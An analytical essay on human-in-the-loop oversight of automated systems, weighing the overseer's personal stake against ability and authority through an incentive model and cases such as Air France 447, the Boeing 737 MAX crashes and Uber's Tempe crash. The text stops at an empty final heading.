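# Human-in-the-loop oversight as a safety mechanism: when the overseer's own stake matters and when efficiency overrides it

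## What the person in the loop is for, and when a stake changes the decision

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person has approved it or acted on it. Hospitals and armed forces use versions of it, and lawmakers often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them. The person is supposed to be a safeguard, and one old explanation of why this should work is that the person suffers if the decision goes wrong.

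That explanation fits some overseers much better than others. An airline captain using the autopilot will die with her passengers if the aircraft flies into a mountain. A remote pilot may have the same instruments, training and authority to take over, but he works on the ground and would survive a crash, though he might lose his job. Job centres in Poland used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into groups, and a clerk could accept or refuse each profile. *Poland*, an article on the system by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reported early statistics in which clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. So low a rate would be acceptable if the profiles were nearly always right, but the clerks' main reason for accepting them was that they had no time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A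 wrong profile could harm the unemployed person a good deal, but it is hard to see how it would harm the clerk.

### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary of human oversight is loose, and military writers use it as much as lawyers do. A human *in* the loop is a person whose approval or action the machine needs before its decision takes effect. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, quotes a 2012 example from Human Rights Watch of robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A machine with a human *on* the loop acts by itself, but the human monitors it and can step in. When the human is *out* of the loop (some writers prefer "off"), nobody approves the machine's decisions or monitors it. Here, "overseer" means a person in or on the loop, and "reviewer" means an overseer whose job is to check single outputs.

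By these definitions, the captain on autopilot and the remote pilot are on the loop, while the clerk is in it. Nothing could officially happen without the clerk, who therefore had the strongest formal position of the three but apparently the weakest reason to use it. A rule that sets a person's place in the loop does not change that person's stake in the result.

A person can also hold the formal position of overseer without having any real control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the phrase "a veneer of human oversight" for what results when a person's job is to approve a decision that a computer has already settled. The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent this. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse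 that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids any action until two competent people have separately confirmed the match, with exceptions for some police and border uses. These requirements cover the overseer's ability and authority but not what the overseer stands to lose.

The same article calls for overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or overlook what it fails to flag, without checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of writing this psychological tendency into a statute. The idea is much older than the Act. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in the Communications of the ACM, recounts that after autopilots were introduced, accident analysts found pilots who had accepted the system's output blindly and others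 who had failed to act because the system had not alerted them.

How much a stake helps depends on what causes the bias. A stake is the obvious remedy if people follow the machine because checking is tiresome and they face no consequences for skipping it, but a threat of punishment may do little if their attention has drifted.

### What the person may contribute

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what the human should do, and they distinguish nine possible roles. Most of the argument about safety depends on a few of the things a human can contribute.

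The plainest purpose of a person in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, with no person involved, flagged people for welfare fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged those who failed to answer, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, but it suggests that human review can remove many errors and still leave a very high error rate.

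A person may also handle situations the designers did not foresee. For example, a pilot can take the controls when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive. In a less dramatic example, also from Crootof and colleagues, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Taking over in an emergency is difficult because someone whose attention has been elsewhere must first work out what is happening, and may have little time to do so.

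A person in the loop can also refuse. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can decline to strike names off a register, even though the machine or the chain of command may have made no error by its own standards. Refusal is not one of the nine roles. The closest is what Crootof and colleagues call friction, the slowing down of automated decisions. Friction gives people time for second thoughts, but a person can slow a process down without refusing anything.

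Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that an overseer can legitimately bear responsibility if he has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An overseer who lacks them becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system he could hardly control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the collision of the US Navy destroyer *McCain*, which had touch-screen steering. The notice showing which station had control of the ship was in such small type that neither of two helmsmen saw that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

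Other reasons for keeping a person in the loop include the dignity of the people the decision affects, the need to explain the decision to them, and the protection of jobs. A regulator may pursue these aims even if they make decisions somewhat less accurate. They are respectable aims, but most have little to do with whether the overseer has a stake in the outcome.

### The kinds of stake

A stake is what the overseer personally loses if the decision turns out badly. The captain risks the same physical harm as the people she protects, which is the strongest form of stake, *shared fate*. A stake can also be financial (such as losing a bonus or the overseer's own money), legal and professional (such as a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of a licence), reputational, or moral (a bad conscience).

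These stakes differ in size and in how reliably they reach the overseer who made the mistake. Bodily harm happens in the accident itself, while a fine or dismissal requires someone to detect the mistake, trace it to the overseer and bring a case, and each step can fail. Insurance can pay the damages, but it can't protect a captain from being killed. Legal blame can fall on the wrong person, as it arguably did aboard the *McCain*. Damage to reputation depends on who hears about the error. Conscience needs no enforcement, but it affects only people who learn how the case turned out, and a clerk who handles a file for a few minutes and never sees it again may not.

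The Polish clerks also had something to lose. They feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision, and a clerk who has departed from the computer has more to explain than one who followed it. Their stake therefore depended on whether they disagreed with the machine, while the captain's depends on the outcome, regardless of who or what chose it.

### When a rational reviewer checks

Suppose a reviewer sees a machine's recommendation and must either accept it or work the case out alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modeled this choice to argue that developers should train machines for the team's performance. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the same model to explain why people follow machines they could have corrected.

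The reviewer, working alone, is right with probability P_H. The machine is right with probability P_AI. Working alone costs review effort λ, the time and attention that an independent judgment takes. The reviewer gains a reward γ if the final decision is right and pays a penalty β if it is wrong, whichever way he reached it. Write S for γ + β, the whole difference that being right makes to him personally. His expected payoffs are then:

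Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × S − β

Judge alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ = P_H × S − β − λ

Subtracting the first from the second, he judges independently only if

(P_H − P_AI) × S > λ.

The left side is the accuracy he would add, multiplied by what accuracy is worth to him. The right side is the effort of checking. He therefore checks only if he is more accurate than the machine by more than λ/S. Bansal and colleagues plot a case with a large margin. The person never errs when he tries, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and the effort of checking counts for half as much as the reward. He accepts the machine's answer whenever it is at least 75% likely to be right, so he knowingly accepts answers with up to a 25% chance of being wrong, even though he could have got them all right himself.

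Holstein and colleagues stress that this reviewer is rational and fully informed. He has no illusions about the machine, and better training or clearer explanations would not change his mind. On their account the fault lies in the incentives, and they expect the worst of it in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads keep effort costly and pay may not reflect what an independent judgment is worth. (They propose a bonus for correct independent work, and tried it on 180 people.)

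Neither paper asks what the check is worth to everybody else, so the next step is an addition to their model and should not count as their result. Let H be the total harm at issue: what everyone together, the reviewer included, loses if the decision is wrong. Treat the reviewer's effort as a real cost to society too, since he could have spent the time on something else. Then society wants the check if

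(P_H − P_AI) × H > λ.

The two conditions differ in a single letter, and much of the dispute about stakes concerns the distance between S and H.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and a check takes $5 worth of effort. Twenty checks then take $100 worth of effort and prevent, on average, a net one wrong decision, so checking benefits society when H exceeds $100. A reviewer with a personal stake of $50 expects to gain $2.50 from a check, which is less than the effort it takes, so he won't make it, while a reviewer with a stake of $500 expects to gain $25 and will. Each makes the same choice whether the harm to others is $200 or $2 million.

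Every case falls into one of three regions.

| Region | Condition | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake decides | The person is more accurate, and H exceeds λ/(P_H − P_AI) | Accuracy 95% against 90%, effort $5, harm $10,000 | Society wants the check; the reviewer with $50 at stake signs, the one with $500 checks |
| Efficiency rightly overrides | The person is more accurate, but H is below λ/(P_H − P_AI) | The same, with harm of $40 | The check costs $5 and saves $2 on average; the machine should decide |
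| No stake helps | The machine is at least as accurate | Accuracy 90% against 95% | A larger stake only gives the reviewer a stronger reason to follow the machine |

In the middle region, a big stake does damage. A reviewer who faces a $500 penalty over a $40 matter will check it anyway to avoid the penalty, and everyone else has to wait.

The boundaries also move as machines improve. If the machine in the example rises from 90% to 94% accuracy, the reviewer's advantage shrinks to one percentage point and the threshold rises from $100 to $500. At 94.9%, the threshold is $5,000. Efficiency then rightly overrides review in many more cases. But if a wrong decision would do $10,000 of harm, society still wants the check at that accuracy, and the reviewer will make it only if he has more than $5,000 of his own at risk. Few employers could impose such a stake on a clerk. They might do better to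 reduce the effort of checking, since halving λ in this formula has the same effect as doubling S.

All of this assumes that the reviewer's stake, like the captain's, depends only on the outcome. A reviewer could instead face a stake closer to the one the Polish clerks feared, in which he pays $500 if he errs on his own judgment, pays nothing if he accepts a wrong answer from the machine, and earns nothing for being right. Accepting the machine's answer then costs him nothing, while judging for himself costs him $5 in effort and an expected $25 in penalties, even though he is still more accurate than the machine. If the penalty rises to $5,000, the expected penalty rises to $250. An employer who punishes errors more harshly to encourage checking could therefore easily get less of it.

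### What the model leaves out

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real people are not perfectly rational, their payoffs may not be linear, and P_H and λ are hard to observe. Careers, colleagues and professional commitment also motivate people in ways that money does not capture. The model assumes that the reviewer takes the machine's stated confidence as accurate, though it may not be. Some other omissions bear more directly on safety.

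P_H and P_AI are averages, so they can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 90% on ordinary cases, where a mistake costs $100. Also suppose that in one case in a thousand a mistake costs $1 million, and that the machine always gets that case wrong while the person gets it right half the time. Judged by the averages, this falls in the region where no stake helps, yet having the person judge every case saves about $500 a case and loses only about $10 in accuracy and effort. A reviewer whose own loss stops at $500 will still follow the machine, because catching the rare case half the time reduces his expected loss by only 25 cents per case. The captain, by contrast, loses most in the same case where everyone else does.

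Reviewers can also skim, but the simple model lets them only accept or start from scratch. If a reviewer can choose how many minutes to spend, and each further minute improves his accuracy a little less than the one before, he stops when another minute is no longer worth it to him, which depends on S. Society would want him to continue until another minute was no longer worth it to anyone, which depends on H. A stake just above the threshold then leads to only a brief look, so it matters how close S comes to H. This strengthens the case for shared fate over a modest fine, which worked just as well in the simple model.

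A personal stake does not keep a monitor attentive for a whole shift. The article in the Communications of the ACM cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people watching a display for rare events found it difficult to keep their attention up for more than about half an hour. In the model's terms, P_H falls as the shift goes on, and raising S does not restore it.

Refusal on moral grounds does not fit into the model. P_H and P_AI are probabilities of a correct decision, and somebody has to settle what "correct" means. If that is the person who gave the order, a machine that carries out a wrongful order scores perfectly, and a clerk's refusal to sign it counts as an error. S does not describe the clerk's motive either. Someone who refuses often loses his job, and sometimes his liberty, and there may be no value of λ or S at which he would have found signing acceptable.

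## The view that the overseer should share the risk

The idea that whoever controls a danger should bear part of it is very old. It appears in the laws of King Hammurabi of Babylon, from the eighteenth century BC. In the translation in Fordham University's *Ancient History Sourcebook*, a builder whose house collapses and kills its owner must die. If the collapse kills the owner's son, the builder's son must die, and if it kills a slave, the builder must give the owner another slave. A physician who kills a patient with the operating knife loses his hands. A judge whose written decision proves wrong through his own fault pays twelve times the fine he set and may never sit as a judge again.

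Of these people, the judge is the closest to a modern overseer, and he stands to lose money and his office. The builder risks his life, but unlike an airline captain, who is aboard the plane if it crashes, he need not be in the house when it falls. He dies only if somebody enforces the law against him, so he can escape the penalty just as he could escape a fine.

Nobody knows whether anyone enforced Hammurabi's code. Roth (1995), in *Mesopotamian Legal Traditions and the Laws of Hammurabi*, admitted that she did not know what the laws meant to people at the time, and argued that the monument also served to remind conquered cities to stay loyal. She later told Archaeology (2016) that legal records of the period match the provisions fairly closely. But the historian Amanda Podany, whom Kiger cites, finds no sign in surviving court records that judges consulted the laws, and Tyndale House's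 *The 'Law Code' of Hammurabi* treats the monument as propaganda rather than legislation. The code is good evidence that the idea existed, but it doesn't show whether the idea made Babylonian houses safer.

### The loss nobody sees coming

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, call the builder's penalty "the best risk-management rule ever" because a builder knows more about his foundations than the client does and can hide a weakness there from an inspector. They want a general rule that anyone whose actions might harm others must risk some harm himself. They accept financial loss or damage to reputation in place of bodily harm, and point out that the Talmud reads "an eye for an eye" figuratively, since otherwise a blind man could put out other people's eyes with impunity.

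People who hold this view worry mainly about an agent who keeps the gains from a risk and passes the losses to others. Suppose a fund manager receives 10% of each year's profit and pays nothing towards losses, though a large loss would end his job. He can earn the fund a safe $1 million a year, or he can sell a kind of disaster insurance that earns $2 million in 98 years out of 100 and loses $150 million in each of the other two. The insurance loses the fund $1.04 million a year on average, but it doubles the manager's bonus in every good year. Allowing for the chance that he loses his job, he can expect to make about $1.8 million from the insurance over ten years, compared with $1 million from the safe strategy.

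The manager also has an 82% chance of getting through those ten years without a loss. If he does, a monitor who judges him by results will see him doing twice as well as a cautious colleague. The monitor would have to wait about 150 years for the chance of a loss-free record at this level of risk to fall to 1 in 20.

Taleb and Sandis derive a formula for what such an agent can expect to earn before the first disaster if his career has no fixed end. In simpler notation it is

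Expected pay ≈ k × G × F / (1 − F)

where k is his share of the profit, G is the average profit in a good year, and F is the chance that a year is good. The last part, F / (1 − F), is the number of good years he can expect before a bad one. For the fund manager this comes to 10% × $2 million × 49, or $9.8 million. The size of the loss does not appear anywhere in the formula, so he would expect the same pay if a bad year cost the fund $15 billion.

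A good record also attracts more money. If the fund grows by 10% after each good year, the same disaster costs $389 million after ten years. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, a mortgage lender whose risks kept growing while it had no losses, until it failed in the subprime crisis.

Now suppose the manager has to pay a penalty when the disaster comes. In any one year the risky strategy is worth an extra $96,000 to him on average, so a penalty of $4.8 million, which he has a 2% chance of paying, cancels its appeal. That is about a thirtieth of what the fund loses. Nobody else has to discover the risk either, because the penalty works through what the manager already knows.​

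The penalty is also more than twice what the manager expects to earn from the risky strategy in ten years, and the part of a fine that he cannot pay does not deter him. Taleb and Sandis claim that no other method of managing risk can replace a stake when the agent knows more than everyone else. That claim is too strong for this example, because a monitor could see the danger immediately by reading the insurance contracts instead of the results. It is more plausible for a builder who has already covered his foundations.

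### Four things a stake might do

Having something to lose can make people try harder. If a reviewer weighs the effort of a check against what he could lose himself, the threat of losing money or a licence will motivate him as well as physical danger would, provided the penalty is large enough and falls on the right person. Physical danger does have a practical advantage over financial penalties, which are limited by what the reviewer can pay.

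Taleb puts more weight on removing careless people than on deterring carelessness. In a later book, *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), he calls a stake "more filter than deterrence", because many bad pilots have died in the Atlantic and can no longer endanger anyone. Bankruptcy can remove a bad forecaster in the same way. For overseers, a licence looks like a better filter, since a regulator can withdraw it after a near miss, whereas a crash also kills the passengers and perhaps a careful colleague. A filter that works only after a disaster is slow when disasters are rare. The fund manager has a 55% chance of finishing a thirty-year career without one, so this mechanism is weakest against the hidden losses that Taleb and Sandis most want to prevent.

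Willingness to bear a risk can also signal to others that something is safe. Taleb and Sandis express this as a bargain, "I buy your goods if you use them", and think helicopter mechanics should be ready to take random flights on the machines they maintain. Passengers who cannot judge the repair can see the mechanic board, but this reassures them only if he understands the danger and could have stayed on the ground. A financial stake can also signal safety if customers can check it, as when a manager puts most of her savings into her own fund. A licence is a weak signal, because careful and careless professionals all have one to lose. Where customers face physical harm, signalling comes closer than the other mechanisms to requiring the overseer to take a bodily risk.

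Finally, sharing the risk gives an overseer a personal reason to refuse dangerous orders. A captain whose airline orders her to take off with ice on the wings could be killed if she obeys. Overseers often have a financial reason to obey, because the employer who gives the order also pays their salary. Licensing can support refusal if the regulator would withdraw the licence of anyone who obeyed.

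Having a reason to refuse does not make refusing easy. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports on a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, which found widespread fatigue and concerns about airlines' systems for reporting it. The association represents pilots, so its findings call for some caution. *Pilot union plans to call on European regulators to close labour loophole* (TimesLIVE, 2026) describes a more useful comparison, from a University of Ghent study of more than 4,000 pilots. The nearly 14% whom airlines did not employ directly were more reluctant to report fatigue. They faced the same danger in a crash as their colleagues but had less secure jobs. Their work may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that job security affects whether pilots act on their own stake in safety.

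Bodily risk also gives an overseer no reason to refuse an order that endangers only other people. A soldier ordered to fire on an unarmed crowd, for example, would not physically endanger himself by firing.

### The pilots' case for two pilots

Pilots' unions are fighting proposals to reduce the number of people on the flight deck. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would manage the aircraft during the cruise while the other rested. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly with occasional help from an operator on the ground. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, objects in *Multiplying Engagement* (2026): "Removing one pilot isn't innovation; it's slashing a safety net for a profit."

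*Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper by the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), makes the fuller case. It argues that a lone pilot would have more work and become more tired. Nobody else would be there to notice the pilot's mistakes, or to take over immediately if the pilot fell ill. The controls would be unattended whenever the pilot went to the toilet. The federations want automation to be "a resource for flight crews, not a replacement". According to FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*, supporters of smaller crews answer that they would cut costs and ease pilot shortages, and that human error often contributes to accidents.

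The unions' argument is mainly about redundancy. Both proposals keep at least one pilot aboard whose life depends on a safe landing, so shared fate alone cannot explain what is wrong with them. The unions come closer to a shared-fate argument when they discuss remote pilots. In *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe*, ALPA says remote pilots cannot match an onboard crew's "training, dedication, and instincts". Passengers may also take the crew's presence as a sign of safety. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, ALPA's president, Ambrosi (2024), cites a poll commissioned by ALPA in which nearly 80% of US adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe.

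The unions also have jobs to protect. In the 1950s an airliner typically had five people in the cockpit, and technology eliminated three of those positions (Fortune, 2022). The federations complain that the new plans aim at "decreasing labor costs", but those costs include their members' wages. Pilots risk their lives if the crew is too small, but they do not pay for an unnecessary second pilot. Manufacturers have the opposite bias, since they profit from selling the aircraft and do not have to fly in them.

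The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a better reason to take the safety claim seriously. It had supported work on reduced crews, but its 2025 risk assessment concluded that nobody could currently show them to be as safe as normal crews. Francis (2025) reports in *RCO Update* that EASA has since shifted part of its work towards "Smart Cockpits", though the union expects pressure for smaller crews to return.

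### Where the argument runs into trouble

A stake can make people too careful. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a test or treatment mainly to protect himself, which is called defensive practice. Taleb recognises this problem in passages from his book that Nat Eliason collected, where he observes that a doctor's legal risk is immediate while the long-term medical risks to the patient stay hidden.

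Suppose a scan reduces the chance of missing a tumour by 1 in 10,000. Missing it would do the patient $1 million of harm, and the doctor would have to pay the full amount. The scan costs the patient $300, including the value of the worry it causes, and costs the doctor nothing. On average it prevents only $100 of harm, but the doctor orders it because it saves him $100 in expected damages. He makes the wrong choice even though his stake equals the harm, because the patient bears the cost of the scan.

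Taleb advises patients to avoid treatment for mild illness and save medicine for rare, severe conditions. That may protect some patients, but it doesn't change the doctor's incentive. A more direct response is to make the decision-maker also bear some of the burden of caution. Shared fate does this to a degree, since a captain who diverts to another airport gets home late along with everyone else, although the airline pays for the fuel.

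A stake also does not help someone who cannot see the danger. A builder who does not know that the ground is soft will build on it no matter how severe the penalty. Nearly 77% of the pilots in a survey that Walsh describes reported microsleeps in the cockpit during the previous four weeks, and a sleeping pilot cannot respond to an incentive. Taleb and Sandis cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and then take more risk. They reply that such people are more likely to ruin themselves and so leave the system. This reply relies on the filter, which may take decades and does not help the people harmed in the meantime.

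A personal stake also doesn't stop someone who wants the harm, like the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner in 2015, or someone who cares little about what happens to him later. A second person with the power to intervene is a more promising safeguard in these cases, which favours the unions' argument from redundancy over the argument from shared fate.

Taleb and Sandis can answer all these cases by pointing out that they call a stake necessary but concede it may not be sufficient. But they also count reputation as a stake, and almost everyone has some reputation to lose. Under such a broad definition, the Polish clerks who approved nearly every computer profile had a stake too. This makes the claim hard to refute, but it also means the claim doesn't help much in deciding which overseers to trust.

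Finally, deliberately exposing a person to harm needs its own justification. Suppose a remote pilot could fly an airliner with 150 passengers, and that a fatal crash kills everyone aboard. Having the pilot aboard puts one more life at risk. It saves lives on average only if her presence reduces the chance of a crash by more than 1/151, or about 0.7%. With a single passenger, it would have to reduce the chance by more than half. On a cargo aircraft with nobody else aboard, it could be worthwhile only if it protected people on the ground or in other aircraft.

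Pilots accept the danger voluntarily and are paid for it, which answers part of the moral objection. Taleb and Sandis also argue from fairness that it is wrong to keep the benefits of a risk while other people bear the harm, whether or not a penalty would change anyone's behaviour. This argument applies well to a fund manager who chose the risk and took a bonus from it. It cannot justify killing the builder's son, who did not choose the risk, and it only weakly justifies threatening a clerk with ruin over a computer system that someone else designed and from which the clerk gains very little.

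## The view that ability and authority matter more than a stake

Threatening the clerk would also be pointless if he could not have corrected the computer. Many lawyers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, start from this problem. In their view, an overseer protects people only if he has the information to see that something is wrong, the skill and time to deal with it, and the power to intervene. If one of these is missing, he will probably fail however much he stands to lose.

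### What automation does to the person watching it

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants. Designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

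Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output, he makes a few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced operator overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings back and forth. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

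The operator then has to work out what the fault is. People learn how a plant behaves by running it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the people monitoring plants in her day were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual work, which the next generation would not have. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

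Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Even a motivated person's attention soon drifts, so Bainbridge concluded that alarms must detect problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who is asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than he does. He cannot follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate.

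In terms of the earlier model, automation lowers the reviewer's accuracy (P_H) and raises the effort of checking (λ). These changes can move a case into the region where no stake helps.

Bainbridge's remedies change the job instead of the operator's motives. She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also thought the computer might have to make decisions at a pace and by methods the operator could follow, even if this was less efficient. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can help, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. That spending would reduce what a company saves on labour by automating.

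### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

Several of these problems occurred within five minutes in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash as a main example of how the nearest person gets blamed. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers turned off the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

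Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which is basic knowledge for them. But these two had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring the aircraft than controlling it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action appeared to cause the stall. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick, and at one point they pushed in opposite directions. All 228 people aboard died.

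The pilots had the strongest possible stake and full formal authority. Elish argues that the rules made them responsible for more than they could realistically control. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot disconnects as designed during a confusing emergency, only the pilot can officially have failed. French investigators named equipment, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

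Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to recover and that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her argument is about who gets blamed. Blaming the pilot may spare the manufacturer, so a larger penalty for the operator could weaken the pressure on the people who can fix the design.

She finds a similar pattern in the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water, wrongly inferred that there was too much, and shut off the remaining pumps. The press blamed human error. But when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not see the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiry.

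### Two cases in which the person had much to lose

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners also had their own lives at stake. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had fitted the MAX with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it was too high. The sensor gave false readings on both flights.

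The Lion Air captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but the plane's MCAS software kept pushing it down. Two switches would have stopped it, but he had to identify the fault while several other warnings were going off. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that the manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for the crew to respond. Boeing had counted on pilots to identify the fault and respond. US investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger.

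A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit with them, used the switches, and landed safely. Both crews had the same stake, so their stake cannot explain why only one survived. The first crew's stake ended when they landed. Their log entry left out important symptoms and the procedure they had used, and the next crew took off without that information.

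By March 2019 Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the trim by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators complained that the final Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's performance. The pilots may well have made mistakes, but they were dealing with a system that most pilots had first heard of four months earlier.

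The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is nearly the opposite case. The safety driver had a clear view, working brakes and full authority to use them. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, found that she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it.

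The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time the classification changed. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, partly so that the driver could take over, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The driver looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and stop in time.

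Sitting in the car gave her only a weak form of shared fate, because a large SUV protects its occupants well when it hits a pedestrian. She was unhurt. She also risked losing her job, since Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone at the wheel. But Uber rarely looked at the footage from its in-car cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. In under a year, the company had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

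The safety driver's largest penalty came from the courts. In 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly and made it harder. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. A few months before the crash, it had removed the second person from each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

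After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. None of these changes required a harsher penalty for the driver.

One employee's carelessness could still explain the Tempe crash, but the Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive into an object on the road. Their own safety was at stake because they were sitting in the car, though they may have assumed that Volvo would not let them come to harm.

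### When the law requires an overseer who cannot correct the machine

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrule risk scores, but usually for the worse in Green's view. They detain people whom the score recommends releasing, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

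The judges' behaviour may partly reflect a stake, although Green does not make this argument. Newspapers will report it if a judge releases a defendant who then kills someone, but nobody will know if he detains someone who would have caused no trouble.

Green's second criticism is that the overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

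Better detectives would not have solved the problem. At that error rate, 96 of every 100 matches are false. Suppose a detective accepts every true match and catches nine out of ten false ones. He still approves nearly 10 false matches along with the 4 true ones, so about 70% of the people he pursues are innocent. Threatening him with dismissal might make him a little more accurate, but improving the system or scrapping it would help far more.

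Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score that never changes a decision is useless, and the court has to ask whether one that does is good enough to rely on.

Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can oversee the particular system, and to win public approval, before using it. Human review does not always fail. He cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Michigan's fraud determinations were wrong much less often when a person took part. These exceptions strengthen his case for testing each arrangement before relying on it.

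### What overseers need, and what they say about the job

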